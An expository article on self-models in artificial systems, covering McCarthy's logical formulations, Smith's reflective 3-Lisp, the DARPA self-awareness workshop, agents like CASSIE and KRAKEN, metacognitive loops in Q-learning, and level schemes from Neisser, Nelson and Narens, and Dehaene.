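# Self-knowledge in artificial systems: what a machine can represent about its own beliefs, abilities and intentions, and how to test it

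## What it means for a machine to have a model of itself

A self-model is information that a system holds about itself and can use to predict, decide or report. A delivery robot might store its own weight, a list of the doors it can open, and the fact that its left camera fails in bright sunlight. A chatbot might answer correctly when a user asks whether it can read a scanned document. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on self-models since at least the 1970s. The early systems reasoned with logical sentences, and programmers wrote the self-knowledge in by hand. Today's language models acquire most of their self-knowledge in training, and nobody can simply look it up. Researchers therefore have to decide what a machine should represent about itself and find ways to test whether it does. A machine with usable information about its own limits can ask for help before it fails,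 and the people who supervise it need its reports about its abilities and intentions to be true.

### From a gauge to a self-model

A battery-powered robot may have a gauge that registers its charge. If a rule sends the robot to its charger when the reading falls below 15 per cent, the robot also has a monitor, which acts on the reading. Many machines have monitors like this. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, list battery monitoring among the simple forms of awareness that existing systems have. But neither the gauge nor the rule holds any information about the gauge, so if the gauge sticks at 80 per cent, the robot keeps driving until its battery runs out.

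A system with a self-model can also represent that it would notice a low battery, or that with a broken sensor it might not. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote both of these down in logic. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives the optimistic case as:

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

In the formula, s and s′ stand for situations, meaning the state of things at some moment. LowBattery(s′) means that the battery is low in situation s′, and Aware(LowBattery(s′)) means that the machine is aware of this. The formula doesn't specify who is aware because there is only one machine. The arrow means "if … then", and ∀s′ means "for every situation s′", so the middle part means that in every situation where the battery is low, the machine is aware of it. The outer Knows(Machine, …, s) means that the machine knows this in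 its present situation, s. The battery may well be full in s, since the knowledge is about how the machine would respond in other situations.

The formula for the broken sensor differs by one sign:

Knows(Machine, ¬(∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that". If something doesn't hold in every situation, it fails in at least one, so the machine now knows that there is some situation in which its battery is low and it doesn't know it. It therefore can't count on noticing a low battery, though it need not expect to miss the next one.

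The position of the ¬ changes what the formula means. If it came before Knows, the formula would mean only that the machine lacks the knowledge in the optimistic case, which is also true of objects that can't know anything. With the ¬ inside, the machine has information about a gap in its own awareness, which a planning program can use, for example by recharging at set times. McCarthy thought that "I am aware that I am aware" had little use by itself, and expected sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be much more useful.

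"The battery is low" is a first-order representation because it is about the world or the task. "I would register a low battery" is a second-order representation because it is about another of the system's own representations. First-order representations can also be about the system itself. The battery is part of the robot, and a complete inventory of the robot's parts would belong to its self-model even if the robot represented nothing about its own representations.

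### In what sense a program believes anything

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) is the classic defence of using words like "knows" and "aware" literally, rather than as metaphors, when describing machines. McCarthy argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it.

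McCarthy's deliberately provocative example is a thermostat, to which he ascribes three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, its own beliefs, or even whether the heat is on. McCarthy admits that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, but the example is simple enough to make clear what ascribing beliefs and goals involves.

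Describing a machine in terms of beliefs is more useful when something breaks. McCarthy's own house was once too hot upstairs because a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. It would have been natural to suspect instead that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. There was no reason to think the system knew that it couldn't turn the water off. A better system would have detected that its attempt had failed, told someone, and adapted. Describing the fault in terms of beliefs and attempts makes it easy to see that the system lacked this self-knowledge and what to add.

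McCarthy gives three reasons to ascribe beliefs to a program even when one has its full listing and could simulate it. The listing does not show the program's state at a given moment, the simulation might be a billion times too slow, and people often find faults faster by asking what false belief would produce them. For example, if a shared computer refuses to run someone's job, it may believe that he has used up his quota. A technician can check that with very little understanding of the code.

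McCarthy limits what we can ascribe to a machine by judging the whole set of beliefs at once. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as observations come in, and, together with the ascribed goals, account for what the machine does. We should also ascribe as few as possible, and none to a stone. This economy matters especially for second-order beliefs. Adding that the thermostat believes that it believes the room is too hot explains nothing more about its behaviour. But suppose a robot's sensor fails and the robot switches to charging every four hours. Something in the robot represents the unreliability of its own readings, and we will predict its behaviour wrongly if we leave this out.

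The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith was more cautious about whose beliefs these are. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), he imagines asking a home computer for the address of a friend's farm and getting an address on the west coast of Scotland. In Smith's view, the computer has printed stored characters and the human reader connects them to the place, so the computer itself has not referred to Scotland. He leaves open whether saying that a program means something is a convenient truth or a convenient fiction.

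Testing doesn't require settling the dispute, because on either view an ascription in McCarthy's sense leads to predictions and can turn out wrong. A more practical difficulty is that two different sets of beliefs might fit the same machine equally well. McCarthy thought this unlikely for systems of practical interest, much as a reasonably long cryptogram almost never has two solutions. It is much less clear whether this holds for a large neural network, which may answer the same question differently when the wording changes.

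### Programs that can read their own state

Smith's thesis contains one of the clearest examples of a program with access to itself. A computer often runs a program using a second program, the interpreter, which reads the instructions and carries them out. As it works, the interpreter keeps an *environment*, a table of variable names and their current values, and a *continuation*, which specifies what remains to be done once the current step has a result. In most languages the running program can't access these, but Smith built a version of Lisp, called 3-Lisp, in which it can. When a 3-Lisp program calls what Smith calls a reflective procedure, that procedure receives the environment and the continuation as they stood at the moment of the call. In one example, the program sets X to 3 and Y to 2 + 2, then calls a reflective procedure that returns the environment. The result is a list that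 pairs X with 3 and Y with 4.

The program can also change what it finds. In another of Smith's examples, a user gives an empty list to a program that computes the sum and the average of a list of numbers. The averaging procedure detects the problem and calls a debugging procedure, which exposes the environment and the continuation. The user looks up the variable, replaces the empty list with −5, 0 and 20, and resumes the computation. The program returns a sum of 0 and an average of 5. The average is correct, but the sum is wrong because the program added up the empty list before the repair. Smith notes that in practice one would redo the whole computation. A person types the commands in this session, but a program could also call them, because they are ordinary 3-Lisp procedures.

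Smith insists that a system and its description of itself must causally affect each other. For example, someone who capsizes a canoe might work out that they should have leaned downstream. They can do this only if they remember what they were doing just before the spill, and it is useful only if it affects their next trip. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, includes the same requirement in the definition of a reflective system, which must reason about itself in such a way that a change in either the system or its representation of itself changes the other. Maes concludes that the system always has an accurate representation of those aspects of itself that it represents.

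The design provides that guarantee, and most of the self-knowledge that people want to test lacks it. The robot's battery sensor is also a causal connection, but its wire can break. Access to a state is also different from a belief about it. A 3-Lisp program can set x to 3 and test whether x is 3, but Smith points out that nothing in the language allows it to assert that x is 3. The program's view of itself is also slightly out of date, because inspecting its state is itself a step. The designer chooses the terms of that view. One could explain Lisp without environments, and a program built on that explanation would get a different description of itself.

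Bryson (2009) recounts that colleagues suggested consciousness is a special sort of self-knowledge, and replies that computer programs already have perfect access to their internal states, down to the instruction they are executing. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) uses "consciousness of self" to mean that a program has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. He sets aside qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as something robots would apparently not need for any behaviour that humans exhibit. The study of self-models concerns information and its use, and does not settle whether a system has experiences.

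### Monitoring, explaining and modelling

By 2004 people were calling many kinds of programs self-aware. That April, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a two-day workshop on the subject. The report by Amir and colleagues distinguishes three things.

*Self-monitoring* means that a system watches, evaluates and intervenes in its own internal processes for some purpose. A system can do this without being able to reason about those processes or anything else. The report's examples are operating systems and insects.

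*Self-explanation* is a system's ability to recount and justify its actions and inferences. It doesn't require a self-model either. Maes describes knowledge bases that attach a record to every item. For example, the item "John's age is 27" has a record showing that the system computed the value and that it depends on John's year of birth and the current year. A program that only printed such records would explain its conclusions well enough without monitoring itself or having any general picture of what it is.

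*Explicit self-awareness*, the workshop's main interest, requires a self-model that the system can use in its general reasoning and can communicate. The nearest built example is probably CASSIE, a conversational agent from the State University of New York at Buffalo. CASSIE's logical language includes a term for itself, an "I", and the system holds beliefs about itself and reports on its past actions. Such reporting is close to self-explanation, though it does not justify the actions. A system with explicit self-awareness alone is easier to imagine than to find. One example would be a reasoning program that has a file of true sentences about itself but no way to watch or log what it does. It could answer questions about its abilities, but the workshop's definition also covers current activities, and on those the file would be out of date within seconds. It is therefore easier to build monitoring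 without a self-model than a full self-model without monitoring.

Amir and colleagues concede that a system can be adaptive and robust without an explicit self-model. They cite work at the University of Maryland on learning programs that recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change. Adding a simple loop that detects a violated expectation, assesses it and picks a response significantly improved the programs' performance. But the lack of an explicit self-model limited early versions of KRAKEN, a program that questioned users to fill a large knowledge base. These versions had no representation of their own goals or of the conversation so far, so they could not choose the question that best served their purpose or detect that they were annoying people. The developers then started representing the system itself in the knowledge base, along with a record of everything the two parties had said.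 The report also borrows a comparison from McCarthy. A fish can't review its swimming when it isn't swimming, or take lessons from a better swimmer, but a swimming robot with an explicit self-model could do both.

### Lasting facts and current states

Only some of the sentences in a machine's model of itself go out of date. "I can climb stairs" states a lasting fact about a robot, while "I am climbing stairs" describes its current state. McCarthy draws the same distinction between a person's knowledge that they speak a little Russian and their knowledge that they are on the way to the supermarket. He advises putting as much of a system's knowledge as possible in the permanent form. Some items, such as an intention to retire to Florida at 65, fall between the two because they are states of mind that can last for decades.

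A robot's correct answer about itself doesn't by itself show privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that outsiders lack. A manufacturer can load the sentence "I can climb stairs" at the factory, and the robot can repeat it without checking anything inside itself. Today's battery reading can't be loaded in advance, but the robot might still guess it well from the clock and its usual rate of use, as any bystander could.

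Most recent experiments on these questions use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network with a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. The prompt is the text the model receives, usually the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. As the network processes a prompt, it computes other numbers, called activations, which change with every input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a narrower set of examples.

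A model's weights or prompt can hold lasting facts about it, while its current states are patterns in its activations. Training does not give a model the guaranteed self-description that Smith built into 3-Lisp. McCarthy remarked that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure and most useful for those whose structure is very incompletely known. Language models fit partly into both groups, since their developers can inspect every number but understand only part of how the numbers produce an answer. When a model writes "I'm not sure", the text alone doesn't show whether the words depend on something in its activations that tracks how likely it is to be wrong, or are there because people often write them at that point in a conversation.

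## What a full self-model would contain

The designer of a self-model needs to know which facts to store, and an evaluator needs to know which to ask about. McCarthy wanted facts in a form that a person or robot could actually learn and use. People, for example, don't learn about themselves as lists of neuron states. McCarthy pointed out that a program could in principle read all of its own memory, which no human can do, but a robot's planner can't readily work out from a memory dump that the robot can't climb stairs.

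### McCarthy's samples

McCarthy had been listing such facts since at least 1985, when his short note *If consciousness didn't exist, we'd have to invent it* gave three components: identifying one's body as a material object, having beliefs about one's own wants, intentions and knowledge, and directly observing one's mental state. By April 2004 his list had twelve entries. He called them samples, "alas not a classification", and hopes and fears do appear both under attitudes and as entries of their own.

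Several entries concern lasting features of the self. One is being a person among other persons, which a small child shows by assuming that it is supposed to do what the other children are doing. McCarthy asked what an artificial agent should know about being one among many, and suggested studying how babies develop this knowledge. Another entry is existing in time, which differs from knowing facts about particular times. He said he didn't know how to represent it or how an agent would use it. The list also covers skills and their limits (he knew a little Russian but no Spanish) and habits, such as often having breakfast at Caffe Verona.

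During a process such as a drive to the supermarket, the driver is aware of how the trip began and where it is going, as well as of the present moment.

Wants can be for states, such as being healthy, or for actions, such as marrying a particular person. Intentions are more specific and often conditional. For example, McCarthy intends to walk home from the office but will accept a ride if offered one. Intentions also direct thought. If he intends to drive through Pensacola, he will think about visiting his colleague Pat Hayes. One could treat intentions as a kind of goal, but McCarthy expected that people would still have to distinguish them from other goals.

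Attitudes can be towards the future, the past, the present or nothing in particular. McCarthy's examples are that he hopes it won't rain tomorrow, regrets having offended a man who he believes would otherwise have supported him, wonders where the dog has gone when he doesn't see it, and likes strawberry ice cream but not chocolate chip. His practical reason for giving robots hopes and fears was that a particular hope can last for years while the brain underneath it keeps changing, so it is a stable thing to store and observe.

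The last entry is noticing that one has incompatible wants. McCarthy gave no example in 2004, but *consciousness* (1987), his message to an AI mailing list, gives a related one. A program might discover that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and try to change the rules that produced these circular preferences.

Observing a preference like that is useful only if the program can do something about it, so McCarthy paired the list with a set of *mental actions*, which include deciding on a goal, dropping an intention and postponing a goal. To postpone a goal safely, the program has to observe which of its goals can wait. McCarthy's example was colouring a map of the United States in four colours so that no two neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will be left for it however the others are coloured, and the program can leave it until last. Once California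 is set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours left and can wait too. Continuing in this way postpones every state, and the program can then colour them all without undoing a choice.

McCarthy's slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (August 2004) list eight mental events: choosing to believe, remembering, considering, inferring, deciding, forgetting, realizing and ignoring. He noted that a logical system would need axioms for the effects of such events. For example, a robot that drops its intention to deliver a parcel should probably also drop its intention to charge up for the trip.

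### Requirements on content and form

The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, set out to define explicit self-awareness, the strongest of the notions that the DARPA workshop distinguished. Schubert's self-model covers the agent's physical characteristics, autobiography, current situation, activities, abilities, goals, knowledge and intentions. He also makes three demands on its form:

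- The agent must store its self-knowledge in a form that is easy to examine and interpret.
- The agent must be able to display this knowledge itself, preferably in ordinary language.
- The same inference processes must work on it as on all the agent's other knowledge.

The third demand requires a system to combine what it knows about itself with its other knowledge. A robot that holds the sentences "I weigh 90 kilograms" and "this footbridge carries at most 80 kilograms" should conclude that it should not cross. Schubert's example of a failure is SHRDLU, an early program that could explain its actions in a world of toy blocks but, in his view, did not really understand its explanations. Language models easily meet the second demand but hardly meet the first, and only experiments can show how well they meet the third.

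A self-model can meet all three demands and still be false. Schubert's paper includes a session with EPILOG, a reasoning system that his group built. A user asks what it can do, and EPILOG answers that it can converse with humans and help solve transportation problems. The second claim was false, but the developers had typed it in to show that EPILOG could use such a sentence, and EPILOG had no way to find out that the claim was wrong.

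In the workshop's report, Amir and colleagues give almost the same list as Schubert, but they leave out physical characteristics and add knowledge of what others know about the system's own knowledge. In poker, for example, bluffing can work if your opponents are unsure how strong your cards are, but it is a bad idea if they are certain. A poker program therefore has to represent its cards, what its opponents believe about them, and what it believes about those beliefs.

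| Item | McCarthy | Schubert | Amir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | In other lists of his | Yes | No |
| Lasting traits, such as being human | Yes | No | No |
| Own past | Existence in time, regrets | Autobiography | Autobiography |
| Current situation | In part ("I see a dog") | Yes | Yes |
| Current activities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abilities | Yes, with limits | Yes | Yes |
| Habits | Yes | No | No |
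| Own knowledge | In the August slides | Yes | Yes |
| Goals or wants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hopes, fears, likes | Yes | No | No |
| Conflicts between wants | Yes | No | No |
| Mental actions | Yes | No | No |
| What others know of its knowledge | No | No | Yes |

All three lists include the system's past, activities, abilities, goals and intentions, but this agreement is weaker evidence because two of the lists are probably versions of the same one. Schubert's list and the workshop's share seven items in the same order, and Schubert cites the workshop. A list may also omit something its author discusses elsewhere. Schubert's leaves out habits, for example, but later in the paper he imagines a robot that knows it rarely gets jokes and concludes that it probably won't get the next one.

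None of the lists includes the reasons behind a system's beliefs. McCarthy had asked for these in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose. He wanted a robot to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, observe how it arrived at its beliefs, and answer "Why don't I believe P?". Most of a robot's important beliefs would come from reasoning that new information could overturn, so it would need to know which ones to reconsider. The workshop report also mentions this need, but not in its definition. In *The overlooked role of self-agency in artificial systems* (2018), Goldberg, Brody and colleagues still argued that many AI systems take too little account of how their own beliefs have changed.

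### Single answers and long-running work

Few systems need everything in the table. McCarthy thought that self-awareness was unlikely to be feasible or useful in a program that just computes an answer, and the workshop report likewise predicts that it will be of interest only for long-lived programs. This seems right for a program that computes square roots, but it is much less convincing for a system that takes questions on any subject, because people will ask it things it doesn't know. In an example from the workshop report, someone asks a system whether any team used radar to identify landmarks in DARPA's contest for driverless vehicles. The system reasons that it doesn't know, that it needs to find someone who does, and that the roboticist Sebastian Thrun may know or may know whom to ask. Even for this single question, the system's first step towards a useful reply is to recognize that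 it doesn't know the answer.

A system that answers one question at a time needs to represent what it knows, what it can do, and the limits of both. It also needs a few lasting facts about what kind of system it is, since a user may ask whether it can see the photograph she is holding up. Most other parts of a full self-model would be of little use if nothing carries over to the next question, because the system would have no autobiography beyond the current exchange and its intentions would end with the answer. Conflicting wants may also be worth representing, since a user can ask for a complete explanation in one sentence, and a system that detects the conflict can point it out.

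When a system runs continuously, its earlier actions and commitments affect what it should do next. In McCarthy's August slides, an automatic car is driving a man named John home when it becomes aware that it is low on fuel. It also knows, permanently, that it must ask permission before stopping to refuel, so it asks. To do this, the car has to combine an ongoing activity, a current state and a lasting rule. Such a system also needs a way to pause and inspect itself. McCarthy thought the hardware for this already existed in the clock interrupt, a signal that regularly suspends one program so that another can run. A higher-level program could use these pauses to inspect and modify the driving program, though he suspected this would require programming language features that nobody had yet designed.

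An agent that repeatedly deals with the same people also needs to track what they know about it, and an agent with a body needs a model of that body. The case for including hopes and regrets is the weakest. An agent that estimates how likely and how desirable various outcomes are already has much of what a hope would provide. A regret is useful mainly for its lesson ("if I hadn't offended him, he would have supported me"), which an agent can apply only if it faces a similar choice again. The same language model may answer one question for one user and spend days on a project for another, so what its self-model should contain depends on how people use it.

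Liu and Schubert (2009), in *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent*, tried to measure how much self-knowledge helps an agent that keeps acting. Their agent, ME, walks, eats, sleeps and answers questions in a small simulated world. In a test they rightly call rather trivial, they considered removing every fact about ME, such as its location and hunger. ME would then be unable to act at all, because the conditions for each of its actions mention ME.

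Knowledge about its own knowledge is more interesting. ME may eat something only if it knows that the thing is edible. In one scenario, it starts out hungry, some distance from a pizza, and doesn't know whether the pizza is edible. It walks to another agent, asks about the pizza, and then goes and eats it. This shows ME using knowledge about its own knowledge, but not how much that knowledge helps. Testing that would require letting ME eat without checking, making inedible food harmful, and comparing the results, which Liu and Schubert had not yet done. ME also assumed that any simple statement it couldn't establish was false. If it didn't know whether there was food, it concluded that there was none, when it should have gone to look.

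### What early systems covered

CASSIE, the conversational agent from Buffalo, represented its situation, its activities and its past well. *Interests and Background Relevant to Self-Aware Computer Systems* (Shapiro, 2004) includes a real conversation in which CASSIE plays a helper robot in a room with several people and other robots. A man named Stu sends it to a green robot and then to Bill, and asks where it is. CASSIE replies that it was near Stu, that it was near the green robot, and that it is near Bill. Later Bill asks whom it has talked to. It answers that it talked to Stu and adds, "I am talking to you."

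*Metacognition in SNePS* (Shapiro, Rapaport and colleagues, 2006) describes the agent CASSIE, whose term for itself is the same kind of term as those it uses for other agents. Three registers, or labelled storage slots, make that term CASSIE's own. They are called I, YOU and NOW, and they hold the terms for CASSIE, for whoever it is talking to, and for the present time. When CASSIE acts, the program that moves its body puts a belief about the action directly into its memory, and NOW advances to a new time. The successive values of NOW order the memories, which lets CASSIE choose between "I was" and "I am".

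Shapiro and colleagues describe these directly inserted beliefs as a model of "first-person privileged knowledge", but being inserted directly doesn't guarantee that they are true. The routine for finding Bill inserts the belief that CASSIE has found Bill, so a bug in the routine could produce a false memory. CASSIE also has no insight into how it performs its basic actions.

The system has four built-in mental actions. It can believe a proposition, stop believing it (without thereby believing the opposite), adopt a policy, or drop one. A policy is a standing instruction, such as to look at a block when it needs to find out whether the block is red. An agent built on the same system can also detect that it lacks information and try to get it. To call someone, it dials the number if it knows it, and otherwise looks the number up and tries again. When a user told it to call Stu, it found no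 number in any source it could reach, so it asked the user for the number, dialled it and stored it.

KRAKEN covered a narrower part of the table, mainly the history of its conversations. Cycorp developed it between 2000 and 2004 so that specialists without training in logic could add to Cyc, a very large collection of common-sense knowledge. According to Matthews's *KRAKEN* (2004), Cycorp demonstrated it on molecular biology, military planning and terrain analysis. *Knowledge Formation and Dialogue Using the KRAKEN Toolset* describes an interface that translates between English and Cyc's logical language. The later record of the dialogue includes what each side said and how the system interpreted the user's words, which the system could use to trace a misunderstanding to its source or work out what the user has already heard. Amir and colleagues call this a first step and don't measure how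 much it helped.

In the third project, the Maryland group added a loop that gave learning programs a very small amount of self-knowledge, and measured the benefit. *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) calls it the *Meta-Cognitive Loop*. It notes a problem, assesses it and guides a response into place. The self-model can be as small as a few expectations about how well things normally go.

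Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, added the loop to a program that learns from rewards by a method called Q-learning. The learner moves around a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. For every square *s* and move *a* it keeps a value Q(s, a), its estimate of how much reward that move leads to, and updates it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

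Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the square it has reached, and max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best move from there. The factor γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less, and α, set at 0.5, controls how far new experience shifts the old estimate. The learner usually makes the move with the highest value, but 5 per cent of the time it moves at random to explore.

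After 10,000 moves, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards. They tried 22 changes, with 20 runs of each, and scored the learner by its average reward as a fraction of the best available. An ordinary Q-learner adapts to such changes slowly, because it has to overwrite its old estimates one at a time. The simplest loop discarded everything the learner knew once the expected reward had failed to appear three times in a row. This helped a great deal when the change was large, such as swapping a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10. But it made performance worse when rewards of 19 and 21 were swapped, because the learner threw away a strategy that was still nearly right.

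A more sophisticated version graded each surprise by its seriousness. After three surprises it started again from scratch if the total was high, and otherwise explored more for a while. Averaged over all the changes, the ordinary learner scored 0.530, the simplest loop 0.545 and the sophisticated one 0.567. The sophisticated version's improvement over the ordinary learner, about 7 per cent, came mostly from the large changes. A version that explored more after every detected problem, whatever its size, scored slightly below the ordinary learner over the whole period, so assessing the seriousness of the surprises contributed to the improvement.

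Anderson and colleagues also give a rule for when a loop like this improves performance, ignoring the resources needed to run it. The loop helps if D × V > F × I, where D is the number of real problems it detects, V the average benefit of responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss in performance from each. The rule leaves out problems that the loop misses. For example, a learner that has learned to avoid a corner with a penalty will rarely go back, so it may take a long time to discover that the penalty has become a reward. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) applies a similar idea to learners that receive corrupted rewards. The learner monitors how stable its learning is, adjusts how far it trusts the process, and has a mechanism for restoring that trust afterwards. In the paper's experiments, this substantially reduced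 failures late in training.

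## How the levels have been ordered

McCarthy did not rank the twelve entries on his list. Other researchers have arranged self-knowledge in levels, but the best-known schemes sort it by quite different things, and hardly any of the researchers who proposed them claim that the higher levels need the lower ones. An evaluator who tests a system only for a high level may therefore miss that it lacks the lower ones.

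### Five selves and five levels

In 1988 the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished five kinds of self-knowledge. As *Remembering Ulric Neisser* summarizes the argument, the kinds of information that people have about themselves differ so much that each plausibly establishes a separate self. Lewis, Chandra and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems*, borrowed the five selves for engineering and matched each with a level of computational self-awareness:

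| Neisser's self | What it covers in a person | Level in a machine | What the system can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Being in this place, doing this | Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now |
| Interpersonal | Taking part in this exchange with someone | Interaction awareness | That its actions and the stimuli it receives belong to interactions |
| Extended | Having a past, routines and expectations | Time awareness | What has happened and what is likely to happen |
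| Private | Having experiences, such as a pain, that nobody else feels | Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints |
| Conceptual | Having a theory of oneself, such as being a father or being intelligent | Meta-self-awareness | Which levels of awareness it has and how it exercises them |

Suppose a camera watches part of a railway station and hands over the people it tracks to other cameras. With stimulus awareness alone, it starts tracking when someone walks into view but keeps no record of who came before. It gains interaction awareness when it learns that its own messages have effects, for instance that camera 4 usually takes over when it announces someone leaving on the left. From many such exchanges, it can build a map of its neighbours. Time awareness adds a history to the map, so the camera can predict that camera 4 will be too busy to respond at rush hour.

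For goal awareness, the camera itself has to represent the network's goal, such as keeping as much of the station in view as possible, so that it can adjust when the operators decide that one platform matters most. A fixed rule that produces good coverage doesn't count, because the camera can't reason about a goal that exists only in its design. With meta-self-awareness, the camera also tracks how well its own map-making works. If updating the map on quiet nights uses more resources than the benefit justifies, the camera can switch to a less demanding method or stop updating it.

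Lewis and colleagues also classify self-awareness by where its information comes from. *Private* self-awareness uses sensors inside the system, such as a thermometer in the camera's housing. *Public* self-awareness uses what the system senses outside itself, including its own effect on its surroundings. Stimulus, time and goal awareness can be private, public or both. Interaction awareness is usually public, and meta-self-awareness is always private.

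The translation changes Neisser's scheme substantially, and Lewis and colleagues say that some of the matches follow only the spirit of the original. Feeling a pain that nobody else feels has little to do with knowing one's goals, which a whole network may share. The bottom level, stimulus awareness, keeps even less of Neisser's idea. Chen, Faniyi and colleagues (2014), in *The Handbook of Engineering Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Systems*, specify that a system with only this level can't tell where its stimuli come from. A camera limited in this way could not distinguish a passing train from a shake of its own mounting, so it hardly has a self in Neisser's sense.

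The engineers also added a requirement that Neisser did not need, which is that a self-aware system must be able to update its knowledge about itself. In their view, if it can't, that knowledge is just the product of an expert's programming. EPILOG's false sentence about transportation problems would fail this test, and so would a true sentence loaded at the factory.

The only general prerequisite Chen and colleagues name is stimulus awareness, which every other level needs. They advise designers to include only the levels that bring some benefit, because the others add overhead. When Lewis and colleagues designed a system that picks cloud services for applications, they used four levels and left out meta-self-awareness. They compared the design with a conventional three-layer one by working through scenarios. They judged that theirs coped better with changing goals and workloads, though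 its parts might have to communicate more. This was a qualitative comparison of whole designs, so it can't show how much any single level contributed.

### Object level and meta level

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) uses only two levels to describe how people manage their own learning. When a student learns vocabulary, memorizing and recalling happen at the *object level*. The *meta level* contains a model of that process, such as an estimate of which words the student already knows. *Monitoring* updates this model with information from the object level. *Control* uses information from the meta level to start, stop or change what happens at the object level, for example when the student decides to move on to the next word.

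A level is "meta" because it contains a model of the other level, which contains no model of it. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments are therefore on the same level. A level can monitor another without controlling it, like a spy who can observe but not interfere, or control it without monitoring it, like a device with no feedback. In the Maryland group's work, the learning program is the object level and the added loop is the meta level.

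A system can have both flows and still monitor itself badly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get everything right on a later test, but they recalled only 49 per cent. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspection the way an optics researcher treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions need studying along with its valid output.

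Monitoring also involves several distinct skills. People can predict how hard an item will be to learn, whether they will still remember an item that they can recall now, and whether they know an item that they can't recall now. These predictions do not correlate highly with one another. Someone who does well on one may do badly on the others, so saying that a system "has a meta level" doesn't tell us much about it.

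### Availability and self-monitoring

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) sorts the brain's computations under three labels. C0 is unconscious processing, which includes complex work such as recognizing a face or parsing a sentence. C1 is *global availability*, in which the whole system can use a piece of information, so that a person can recall it, act on it and talk about it. C2 is *self-monitoring*, in which a system obtains information about its own processing, such as how likely a decision is to be right.

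"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" illustrates the levels with a car's low-fuel light. In an ordinary car the light is C0. It comes on, but nothing else changes, and the car drives past petrol stations even if they are on its electronic map. With C1, the fuel reading would reach the car's other modules, which could work together to find a station. With C2, the car would also keep a list of its own subprograms, estimate how likely each one is to succeed, and detect when a part fails.

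Dehaene and colleagues argue that C1 and C2 are "orthogonal", meaning that a system can have either one without the other, even though the numbering suggests an order. Their example of C2 without C1 is typing. People slow down after a typing mistake even when they don't consciously notice it, so something in them has registered the error without making it available for report. Their example of C1 without C2 is a memory that a person can recall and talk about without an accurate sense of how reliable it is, which can lead to false memories.

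These examples don't quite establish full independence. Someone with a false memory may be very confident in it, which is poor self-monitoring rather than none. The paper also describes a brain signal that appears after errors. In both one-year-old infants and adults, it appeared when the stimulus was visible but not when it was invisible. It seems that a slip of the fingers can go unnoticed and still produce an error signal, while a mistake about an unseen picture may produce none. Elsewhere in the paper, Dehaene and colleagues write "largely orthogonal", which fits the evidence better.

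Critics objected in a letter to the same journal that neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience, but this is a separate question from self-knowledge.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) have since applied it to a language model in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a study in which researchers at Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations that the model was ready to put into words. The model could use these representations in many kinds of reasoning, which Dehaene and Naccache count as C1. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced its representation of "Spanish" with "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when it did the more routine task of continuing the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

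According to Dehaene and Naccache, the base model, which is Claude before the training that makes it an assistant, already has C1 but shows no apparent C2, while the assistant shows preliminary signs of C2. For example, "damn" and similar words became active inside the assistant after it failed to suppress something as instructed. If this holds up, the base model is an artificial case of C1 without C2. However, the researchers' method detects only what a model is ready to report, so it would miss any self-monitoring in the base model that worked like the typist's. Dehaene and Naccache call for tests of whether these representations include the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

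### Four targets of awareness

In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort awareness by what it is about. *Metacognition* is about the system's own thinking, *self-awareness* about the system itself, *social awareness* about other agents and their norms, and *situational awareness* about the rest of its surroundings.

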